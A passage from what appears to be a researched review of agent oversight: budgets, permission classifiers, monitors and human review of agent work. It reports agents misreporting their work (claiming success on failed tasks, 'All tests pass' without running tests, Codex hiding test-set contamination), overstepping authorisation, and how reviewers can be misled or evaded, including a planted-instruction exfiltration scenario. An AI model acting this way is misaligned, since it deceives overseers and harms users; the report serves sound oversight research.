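2. If the model requests a web search, the program adds the request and a reply to the conversation.
3. The program sends the longer conversation back to the model.
4. This continues until the model stops requesting tools.

This code sets no limit on the number of searches or on time. Its "break" command ends only the inner loop, which goes through the tools requested in one reply. The outer loop then calls the model again.

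A step limit on the whole agent might not help, because the loop is inside the function that the rest of the program uses to get an answer from the model. An outer counter could record 200 searches as a single model call. A limit of ten turns per run can also fail if another part of the program can reject the agent's answer and restart it any number of times. The program could then run indefinitely without any run exceeding ten turns.

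Retries caused 17 of the 68 loops, the largest group. In an assistant from NVIDIA, if the model returned an empty answer, the program added the message "Respond with a real output" and tried again, with no limit on attempts. This works if the failure is temporary, but otherwise each attempt fails and makes the conversation longer. An outsider might also cause a persistent failure deliberately, for example with a document that the agent can't process.

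Because the scan read code without running it, it can't show how often these loops run out of control or what they have cost. It also can't detect an agent that makes no progress within a properly limited loop, such as one that keeps reopening the same two files until it reaches its step limit. The scan covered only Python projects that used one of eight frameworks, and it missed at least seven loops that the researchers found with other methods. Runaway agents could therefore be much more common than the figure of 0.7% of projects suggests, or many of these loops might never cause trouble.

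### Sixty-three budget overruns

Some overruns have already cost people money. For *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". Of the 110 reports Khan kept, 63 were confirmed overruns. Most of the others were requests for a budget feature or admissions by developers that one was missing or broken.

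One user reported unintentionally spending about $2,150. Another spent $235 in four days because Claude Code got stuck repeatedly compacting its history. In another project, a component meant to monitor the agent used up to 2 million tokens in a single call.

Khan grouped the 110 reports by cause. Retry loops were the most common cause (27 reports), followed by poor tracking or reporting of costs (22). In 13 reports the text sent to the model kept growing, in 12 the framework had no working budget feature, and in 11 the problem arose when an agent delegated work to several others. A second person sorted the same reports and agreed only moderately with Khan's groupings, so the counts are rough. Khan also chose projects partly because they showed signs of budget problems, so the catalogue can't show how common overruns are.

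Khan then gave several frameworks the same task, which led the agent to keep retrying, with a budget of two cents:

| Kind of limit | Runs that went over budget |
|---|---|
| Steps or turns (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen) | 30 of 30 in each |
| Money, checked after each call (two tools) | 30 of 30 in each |
| Money, set aside before each call | 0 of 30 |

The step limits failed because they didn't measure money. That isn't a fault in the frameworks, but Khan included them because people use step limits to control spending. The tools that checked after each call did track spending, but they could count the price of a call only once it was over. One extra call matters a lot with a two-cent budget, but it usually wouldn't with a $20 budget unless it was about as large as the 2-million-token call.

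The 30 runs in each test were nearly identical because Khan had turned off most of the model's randomness, so they show how each mechanism works but don't count as 30 independent results. In another 160 runs, which varied more, setting money aside before each call also kept every run within budget.

Khan wrote a budgeting program in Rust, but for a single agent, a four-line Python counter worked equally well. Both estimate the most the next call could cost and refuse it if that exceeds the remaining budget. A cautious estimate leaves money unused. In one test with a five-cent budget, the Rust program refused 18 of 40 tasks even though it had spent only four cents. The estimate can also be too low when providers charge for a model's hidden reasoning, because the usual limit on output length may not cover that reasoning.

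Several agents working in parallel can overspend even if each checks the budget first. In another of Khan's tests, three agents checked the shared budget before any of them had recorded its spending. Each found enough for its own call, and together they spent 15% more than the limit. Making them reserve money one at a time solved the problem. A provider's spending limit on the whole account is harder to bypass, but it can't control how much each agent spends within a session.

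### How high should the limit be?

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding*, tested four step limits on an agent that answers questions about long videos:

| Limit | Approximate tool calls | Correct answers | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25 | 41.9% | 37,500 |
| 100 | 33 | 42.9% | 37,800 |
| 125 | 42 | 43.8% | 42,000 |
| 150 | 50 | 42.9% | 44,700 |

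Doubling the limit from 75 to 150 increased token use by 19% but made almost no difference to accuracy. The accuracy differences are well within the margin of error of about six points either way. However, the researchers chose the 217 questions because another model had failed to return an answer to them, often after getting stuck in a loop. Extra steps probably help least on questions like these, so the result doesn't show that 25 tool calls are enough for ordinary work.

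The coding runs at the start of this section gave the opposite result, because nearly all of the runs that hit the limit were slow rather than stuck. A step count alone doesn't show whether a run is slow or stuck. The limit also distorted the researchers' test of how much detail to include in a task description. Agents with sparse descriptions needed more turns, so the limit stopped them more often.

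Costs vary too much to base a spending limit on a typical run. *TraceLab* found that the median coding session cost $0.61, the average was $9.70, and the most expensive 1% cost $178 or more, so that 1% must account for at least 18% of all spending. A limit of $1 would interrupt a large share of sessions, while a limit of $178 would affect only one in a hundred. Even when an agent repeats the same task, the most expensive runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, according to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026).

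A firm could at first set the limit a little above the longest successful runs in its own records of similar tasks. If someone reviews each run that hits the limit, the firm will also learn whether the limit mostly stops stuck agents or slow ones.

### Do agents know when they are failing?

An agent that recognised a hopeless task could stop long before reaching its limit. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BAGEN* with five models on four kinds of task: puzzles, searches, coding and managing a warehouse. They recorded complete runs, then showed the model each run up to a given step and asked it either to estimate how much more of the budget it would need or to declare the task impossible.

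All five models were too optimistic on all four kinds of task. In runs that failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That figure dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at predicting whether they would succeed.

Yet ending each run at the first verdict of "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because the models sometimes gave that verdict on tasks they would have completed. The token savings are compatible with the late alarms because a single early "impossible" would end a run, even if the model would have given a different verdict at the next step.

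Whether this is worthwhile depends on the value of the work. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks at $1 each and fails at 30. Stopping at "impossible" would save roughly $8 to $19 and lose two to four successes. If each completed task is worth more than about $12, the firm would lose money even with the most favourable combination of these figures. It could instead pause the agent and ask a person whether to continue, which would preserve the successes but take some of that person's attention.

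The savings are also estimated from recordings and exclude the cost of asking the model for a verdict at every step. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may judge better. Training on examples raised a small model's accuracy at predicting success on the puzzles from 25.5% to about 90%, although it remained poor at estimating how many tokens it would need.

Newer agents can still mismanage a budget they can see. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave ten models tasks such as labelling millions of products, with limits of 5 million tokens and ten hours. The agents could check their remaining budget at any time and were told that the scaffold would stop them at the limit. They hit the token limit in 21 of 60 runs, and in eight of those they had not produced the required file. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol planned to keep "an eye on the budget",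 then launched a script that made thousands of model calls and soon used up the rest.

Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs without stopping the agents at the limit. Some results improved greatly. On the task of detecting AI-written text, Claude Opus 5's average score rose from 0.71 to 0.93, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Other results barely improved even without the limit.

### Stop, answer or hand over

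How the scaffold handles a run that reaches the limit can matter as much as the limit itself. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined a limit that about a quarter of a coding agent's runs would exceed. Ending those runs as failures saved 13% to 21% of the cost but reduced the success rate by 8 to 16 percentage points. Submitting whatever code the agent had written by then saved the same amount and reduced the success rate by at most 4.3 points. In many of those runs, the agent had apparently already solved the problem but kept working.

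The scaffold warns the video agent when it has used 65%, 80% and 90% of its allowed steps. When there is no room for another tool call, the scaffold turns off the tools and requires an answer. With the warnings, the share of runs without an answer fell from 14.7% to zero, accuracy rose from 35.0% to 43.8%, and average token use fell by about 12%. Yang and colleagues credit the warnings, but the forced answer should have prevented unanswered runs by itself. It may have been turned off in the runs without warnings, in which case the experiment can't separate the two effects.

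A forced answer is riskier when nobody knows that the scaffold forced it. More than half of the answers to the video questions were wrong, even though the questions were multiple choice and a guess was sometimes right. If the invoice agent has to give a total after reading 30 of 42 files, the total will probably be wrong but look like any other. The scaffold should mark the answer as incomplete and prevent the agent from emailing it.

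The other option is to hand the task to a person with a summary, much as Claude Code does after repeated denials. The bookkeeper might learn that the agent has matched 35 invoices and spent its last ten steps trying to open a file that needs a password. Supplying the password would be more useful than allowing another 50 steps. The scaffold has to reserve enough of the budget for this summary, and it should take the completed actions from the trace in case the model's account is wrong.

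A handover preserves the work, but the task waits until somebody responds. None of these experiments tested whether people make good decisions at that point. Someone who gets many such requests may click "continue" as automatically as people approve commands. Frameworks also vary in how well they support a handover. Khan quotes a developer of OpenAI's agent toolkit who was asked about reaching the turn limit and replied, "We don't have anything amazing here right now".

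### Harm within the budget

A budget limits waste and running time, but an agent can still do harm with a single early action, as with the invoice agent's deletion at step 4. Lowering the limit from 50 steps to 20 would not prevent that deletion and would stop more of the useful runs before they finish.

Limits on risky writes come closer to controlling harm because they cap the actions that can cause it. If the invoice agent may send only one email, a retry loop can't send the finance director 200 copies. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that manage computer networks and services, recommends separating tools that read from tools that write. It also recommends giving each level of autonomy its own permitted tools, budget, checks before changes and rollback plan.

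Limiting the number of writes an agent can make doesn't limit their size or ensure that they are correct. An agent allowed one payment could pay any amount unless the amount is also limited, and one email is enough to send a bank statement to the wrong person.

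## Can a model decide which actions a person needs to see?

A permission classifier can take over most approval decisions, and in Anthropic's tests it stopped many more dangerous commands than people did. It is weaker at judging what the user has authorised. It may correctly label a deletion as dangerous but wrongly label it as something the user asked for. It can also miss danger hidden inside a program that a command runs.

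Anthropic has published the most detail about auto mode, the permission classifier in Claude Code. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), terminal sessions on every plan have started in auto mode by default since version 2.1.283.

### How auto mode sorts actions

When the agent requests a tool call, the scaffold handles it like this:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run immediately. So does anything that a narrow standing rule allows.
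2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run, because people can review them with version control, which is software that records each change.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.

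The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic leaves out the explanations because the agent could use them to persuade the classifier that a harmful action is safe, and the results because they may contain planted instructions. But if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", which the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

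Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs to the classifier. Adding the explanations and results made it worse at catching overreach. It missed the least overreach when it saw only tool calls, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested. By August, Anthropic had added a few facts about the agent's environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command could discard unsaved work.

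The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user authorises it. In the invoice task, the bookkeeper asked for an email to the finance director, so the classifier should allow it. Nobody asked for a deletion, so it should block a command that deletes the duplicate invoice. But the classifier can't check the total in the email, because it never receives the invoices.

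When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. If the agent is running unattended, the scaffold ends the run instead. Before either limit is reached, the user has input on a blocked action only if the agent asks for it.

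### Ten thousand actions

Anthropic's March 2026 error rates, 0.4% for false stops and 17% for missed overreach, are for the two checks together. Anthropic also gave the rates for the quick check alone. Applied to 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, the two sets of rates give roughly these results:

| Checks used | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions stopped |
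|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 9 | 1 | 850 |
| Both checks | 8 | 2 | 40 |

The slower check lets through about 800 more harmless actions and one additional dangerous action. Even with both checks, about five out of six stops are mistaken. Most of these mistakes cause little disruption, because the agent can usually find another way to do the job without involving the user.

A count of blocked actions is therefore weak evidence about safety. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of one team's sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But a classifier that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions would block at least one action in about 10% of 26-action sessions, even if every action were harmless.

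The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it rests on only 52 cases, and it may be too low. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Such overreach may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something for consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't authorised it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found made the classifier worse overall.

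### The same commands, with and without people

For the August 2026 comparison, Anthropic ran the classifier on the dangerous commands it had shown to the 1,053 testers, one command each. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier blocked 937 commands (89.0%). Adding the testers' refusals would have raised this to 943 (89.6%), but would have required asking a person about every action. The testers refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Perhaps the commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognize as harmful.

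People may add much more when the danger depends on something only the user knows. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, and the testers had little private knowledge to contribute because they were working in an unfamiliar environment. The bookkeeper might know that the October folder is the only copy, or that the finance director left the company last week. If those facts appear nowhere in the messages or tool calls, the classifier can't take them into account, but the bookkeeper could do so if they read the prompt.

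### What the production sessions can't settle

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had requested them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

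This doesn't prove that auto mode prevented harm, because Anthropic did not assign sessions to the two modes at random. One engineer Vorwerck interviewed leaves auto mode when working on production systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more work that could cause serious harm and will look worse even if both modes are equally safe. Selection could also hide some of auto mode's benefit, for example if people use it for longer jobs, which give the agent more opportunities to do harm in each session.

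The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often, the rate of serious harm across all sessions would be the same in both modes. That might happen if the systems also flag blocked attempts. Anthropic does not report how often sessions in each mode were flagged. Assigning the starting mode at random and counting harm in all sessions would be a much better test.

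### Vague requests

Auto mode did much worse in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. In one, a user asks the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also runs similarly named jobs the agent must leave alone. Across all the requests, the agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, 142 of which exceeded what the user had authorised.

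| Actions counted | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| Those the classifier evaluated | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The other 51 unsafe actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored data, it often edited the file that listed the data instead. Reviewing such an edit later may not help if another program has already acted on it.

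These miss rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic collected cases from ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side in simulated systems. They also tested the version from April 2026, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. Their results are more useful for showing where the classifier fails than for estimating how often. The results fit Anthropic's explanation that the classifier too readily treats the user as having consented.

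Overall, auto mode made little difference on these tasks. The agent safely completed 32.8% of them with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks. The user could easily have clarified many of the requests, since people usually know which jobs are theirs.

### Judging what a command actually does

Like a person reading a prompt, a classifier often can't tell from a command's text what code it will run.

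Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built Caper, a system that runs a command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper saves the state of an isolated environment, runs the command there without network access and records what happens. A model then receives a short report of the files changed, secrets read and connections attempted. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

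The researchers tested it on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a matching version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| What the model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Also a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
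| Also the observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the model didn't observe the effects, it avoided most of the harm only by blocking most of the harmless tools too. Auto mode blocked 3.9% of the harmless twins, but 62.7% of its dangerous tasks ended in harm. These figures don't cleanly measure Anthropic's product, because the researchers ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier.

Caper's decisions took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. But Caper covers only shell commands, and because it can't undo a sent email, its trial run has to stay cut off from the outside world. A malicious program could also detect the trial run or delay its harm until afterward.

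### Codex reviews only what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI's Auto-review leaves the classifier with fewer decisions. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, and a separate reviewing agent evaluates only requests to go beyond it, for example to use the network or edit files elsewhere. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

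- 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review.
- The reviewer approved 713 others.
- It denied seven. The agent found another way forward after four of these denials and stopped to ask the user after three.

Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. These figures measure how often the system interrupts people, but not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. The reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. Anthropic's classifier caught 83% of a different set of cases, taken from real work, so the higher rate doesn't show that the reviewer is better.

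Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the Codex reviewer receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. It can also look up missing information. This access could let it check whether "job abc123" appeared in a list, but also exposes it to planted instructions. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer may still refuse it.

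Trębacz and colleagues found cases where people or other models misled the reviewer into approving a command. They also warn that Auto-review can't be relied on to stop a model that hides its aims, because the model could make a harmful request look innocent or act inside the sandbox, where nothing is reviewed.

### Planted instructions and Willison's objection

Anthropic commissioned two outside tests of auto mode. After it strengthened the classifier, the miss rate on Apollo Research's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs measured how often planted instructions succeeded:

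| Agent | With automatic review | With permission checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly all of these attacks without auto mode, so we can't infer much about the classifier from the absence of successful attacks with it on. The 720 attempts were also ten repetitions of 72 scenarios, which makes them weaker evidence than 720 different attacks would be. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test.

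Willison points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about planted instructions. He imagines a software package whose documentation includes an instruction for the agent to run a helper program before testing the code. The helper is supposed to download some files but actually sends out all the data it can reach. He doesn't see how any version of auto mode could stop this.

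Running the helper in a system like Caper might reveal that it reads passwords or tries to contact an unknown server. But network use would look normal for a program presented as a file downloader, and the program could be written to steal nothing until the trial run is over. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm if an attacker took control.

Anthropic replies mostly by comparing the model with human reviewers. Its employee Cat Wu told Willison that for planted instructions and data theft, "the risks are far lower than the average human reviewer". This is a good argument for replacing routine prompts that people barely read, but it is less persuasive where one missed action could empty a bank account and a careful reviewer is available.

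Anthropic advises reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems by hand, and some customers in Vorwerck's article go further. For example, an engineering manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people.

### An alarm for a failing run

A model can also help decide when a person should look at a run that is going badly, even if no single action is dangerous. The agent's own reports are unreliable. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent on 361 desktop tasks. The agent failed 71 of them and claimed success on 64 of those. It had an option to declare failure but never used it.

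CURA is an alarm that monitors the agent from outside. At each step it combines six signals, including how much the agent writes, phrases such as "going in circles", and unexpected changes on the screen. It then updates a running score:

W(t) = max(0, W(t − 1) + S(t) − 0.5)

W(t) is the score after step t, and S(t) measures how unusual the step was compared with successful runs. The score rises over a series of unusual steps and falls back towards zero when steps are ordinary. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold. The researchers used successful runs to set the threshold, so that they could be 95% confident that no more than 10% of such runs would trigger a false alarm.

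At that setting, the alarm caught 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and sounded in 6.6% of successful runs. That is about 30 correct alarms and 19 false ones. In a stricter test on new runs, CURA caught 41% of failures, while a similar alarm based only on the amount of text caught 34%.

The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures, and it holds only under similar conditions. When the researchers gave the agent a stronger planning model, the false-alarm rate tripled. CURA also misses failures that happen quickly and without visible trouble, so it might never flag an agent that confidently emails the wrong total. It caught 61% of failures on tasks that used several applications, but none on document tasks.

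When an alarm sounded, the researchers had a stronger model step in. It intervened in 38 of 70 reruns of failed tasks and rescued 23. They did not test whether a person would do as well.

### Do agents ask at the right moments?

An agent deciding whether to ask for help can keep trying after the evidence shows it is stuck, or hand over a problem it could have solved (*Knowing When to Stop*, 2026). Current agents often fail to ask when they should. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), models had to decide whether to ask for missing information, and none recovered more than a fraction of the performance it achieved with complete instructions. Training one smaller model to ask better questions improved both its questions and its results, including on a different type of task.

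*Coding Agents Are Guessing* tested five combinations of model and scaffold on 69 operations tasks, such as deleting old branches, with instructions of varying clarity. Agents asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending on the combination. In runs where they acted, they affected the wrong object 9.6% of the time when the target was clearest and 75.1% of the time when it was vaguest.

Agents asked more often when the target was unclear, but not when a mistake could do more damage. They acted in 65.5% of runs on low-impact systems and 64.0% on shared or production systems. The researchers suggest that an unclear target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, while high stakes don't. The same model asked in 31.8% of runs in the Codex scaffold and 10.5% in another, perhaps because Codex makes asking easier. The models were small or are now old, so current ones may ask at different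 rates.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in 20,160 runs where the instructions were either complete or had a vague or missing part. Agents often failed to finish when the goal was unclear. When the limits on their actions were unclear, they finished almost as often as usual, but the share of runs that respected those limits fell by 73 percentage points.

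The researchers estimated what would have happened if someone had answered the agents' questions with complete information. The agents would have finished some of the work they had left incomplete, but most of the violations would have remained. An agent that doesn't know which file to use has a reason to stop and ask, but it can carry on without knowing about a restriction. If the bookkeeper forgets to mention that the auditor is allowed to see only summary totals, the agent may send the full invoices without asking.

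## Do people notice when an agent's finished work is wrong?

People often accept finished work from an agent that is wrong, especially when it passes the checks they have. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained a silent defect. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

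### An agent that was sometimes silently wrong

Each participant did six short Python programming tasks, such as calculating what each club member owed. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements.

Participants could reread the requirements, edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality, so they had a reason to look further.

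Reviewers' confidence barely depended on whether they had succeeded. In the first half of the study, their confidence averaged 4.3 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.1 when they hadn't. An employer who asks reviewers how sure they are would therefore learn very little about which work is safe to use.

### Where the reviews broke down

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did at least one check of the code beyond the required one. They examined a risk relevant to the task in 40 cases, produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 of those, and recognised the defect in 30. They fixed it in 26 of those 30. They also fixed the defect in two other cases without a targeted check, once by reading and editing the code.

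| How the case ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Only the required check | 6 |
| Extra checks, but only general ones | 23 |
| A check for a plausible problem that wasn't there | 5 |
| Evidence of the defect, but the person misread it | 5 |
| Defect recognised but not fixed | 4 |
| Defect fixed | 28 |

Of the 43 failures, 29 happened because nobody tested anything specific to the task. When people saw evidence that revealed the defect, they fixed it about three quarters of the time.

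General checks included running the supplied example again and asking the agent to check its own code. The billing task shows why these can fail. The code had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but it ignored refunds too. Here are three tests that someone might try:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| A $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
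| A $50 charge and a cancelled $30 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

Only an example with a refund can expose this error. Any example without one, including the sensible test with a cancelled charge, gives the right total however many times someone runs it.

People fixed the defect in 9 of 12 cases on the billing task, the easiest of the six, but in 1 of 12 on the hardest, which was to merge overlapping class times. The faulty code for that task also merged back-to-back classes, and to see this, a person had to try two classes where one ended at the exact minute the other began. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

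Similarly, a general check would miss the invoice agent's error of adding euros as if they were pounds. If the bookkeeper adds the same four numbers again, the total will match.

### Skill, time and a second round

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The difference in skill matters for anyone who uses an agent to do work they couldn't do themselves, because they are also the least able to check it.

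People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so the study doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped people catch the defects they missed. But the successful reviewers also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), which suggests they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably separate successes from failures.

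After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done, then gave them three more. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% (10 of 36) to 51% (18 of 35). The rate of extra checks stayed at about 92% in both rounds, but participants recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%, and their checks seem to have been better targeted. Nobody did the second round without feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

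After the feedback, one participant decided that there "might be a trap in the questions", a reasonable guess because the agent's code was wrong in four of the six tasks. People have much less reason to look for traps when an agent is nearly always right, so they may catch fewer silent defects at work than in the study.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task the agent completed correctly came in between. This is only suggestive because those 11 cases came from six people, the tasks differed in difficulty, and overall people did about equally well before and after a visible failure.

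### A better display of the agent's steps

People might find more errors if they could see more easily how the agent reached its answer. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, which reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, the web-browsing prototype in which users help write the plan.

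In the first study, people supervised three tasks at once with the ordinary display, which lists every step with summaries and screenshots. The results were wrong in 16 of 31 completed attempts. The worst task, calculating what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, went wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and made an estimate. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Participants also found the display long and repetitive.

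The second study compared three shorter summaries, which the researchers made by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's actions. Another was a written explanation with links to screenshots. The last listed the requirements that the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants had to judge whether finished answers were correct:

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
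|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Explanation with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with different questions, only two of which had wrong answers, so the questions may explain part of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can visit sensible websites in a sensible order and still copy the wrong price from one of them, and a flowchart shows the order of the visits much more clearly than the price.

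For the third study, the researchers built an improved display around the list of requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it led to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new people judged eight answers each, half with the improved display and half with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong.

Accuracy was 77% with the improved display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference that could easily be chance. Judging from the published averages, people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came entirely from two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected with the ordinary display. When people spotted a wrong answer, they took about 230 seconds with the improved display and 271 with the ordinary one, though this difference could also be chance.

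Confidence changed more. Among people who accepted a wrong answer, it rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. With so few cases the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed. They had based the ticks on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. People saw what looked like a second opinion, but it was the agent's first opinion in a different format. (The ledger for approval requests avoids part of this problem by taking its facts from recorded tool calls.)

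People also tended to check the easy parts, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text. If those parts were correct, people had a reason to feel more confident, even though the error was somewhere else.

### What the agent's report leaves out

Many people read only the agent's closing message and never open the log of its actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the logged actions in thousands of real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims. On average, the agent mentioned about one action in eleven.

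A short report has to omit most of the 59 actions, and readers wouldn't want them all. But it gives readers little warning of trouble. Reports were almost as complete in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code as in those where the developer left it alone.

Some of what agents reported was wrong. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running any tests. Another reported sending its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the trace contained no such action. We can't tell from the study how common this is, because the judgments of the model that assessed the claims often differed from those of a person who checked a sample. A reviewer can check claims like these by searching the trace for the action that would have produced the result.

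When an agent followed its plan, its report matched its actions fairly well. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't know why. The effect is a problem for developers who judge the work by the plan they approved, because the report may match that plan most closely when the agent did something else.

The most important thing an agent fails to mention may be a choice it made. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Codex had to choose the best version of a program that sorts items into categories. One version used additional training examples and got 90 of 120 test items right, compared with 86 for the original. But eight of the 80 additional examples were slightly altered copies of test items, so the comparison was unfair. Codex delivered that version and reported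 an improvement without mentioning the copies.

When the researchers added a tool that made Codex review its evidence before reporting, Codex traced the examples to their source, told the user and kept the original version. They ran the case only once with the tool and once without it, so the tool may not fully explain the result.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether models could find such choices in 100 real coding sessions in which the user had later objected to something the agent decided. Eight models read the record up to the objection and had to identify the decision that most needed the user's confirmation. Given the raw record, they cited a correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions, depending on the model. When the researchers grouped the record by task, so that each request appeared with the actions and replies that followed, the range rose to 37% to 61%.

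These models would also raise many false alarms. In a separate test with the grouped record, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the sessions that contained a choice worth raising, but also 84% of those that didn't. GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the first group and 16% of the second. A person who relied on Luna would have to review nearly every session, while one who relied on GLM-5.3 would miss almost half of the sessions with a choice worth raising. The study didn't test whether people make better decisions with help from either model.

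### Evidence that doesn't come from the agent

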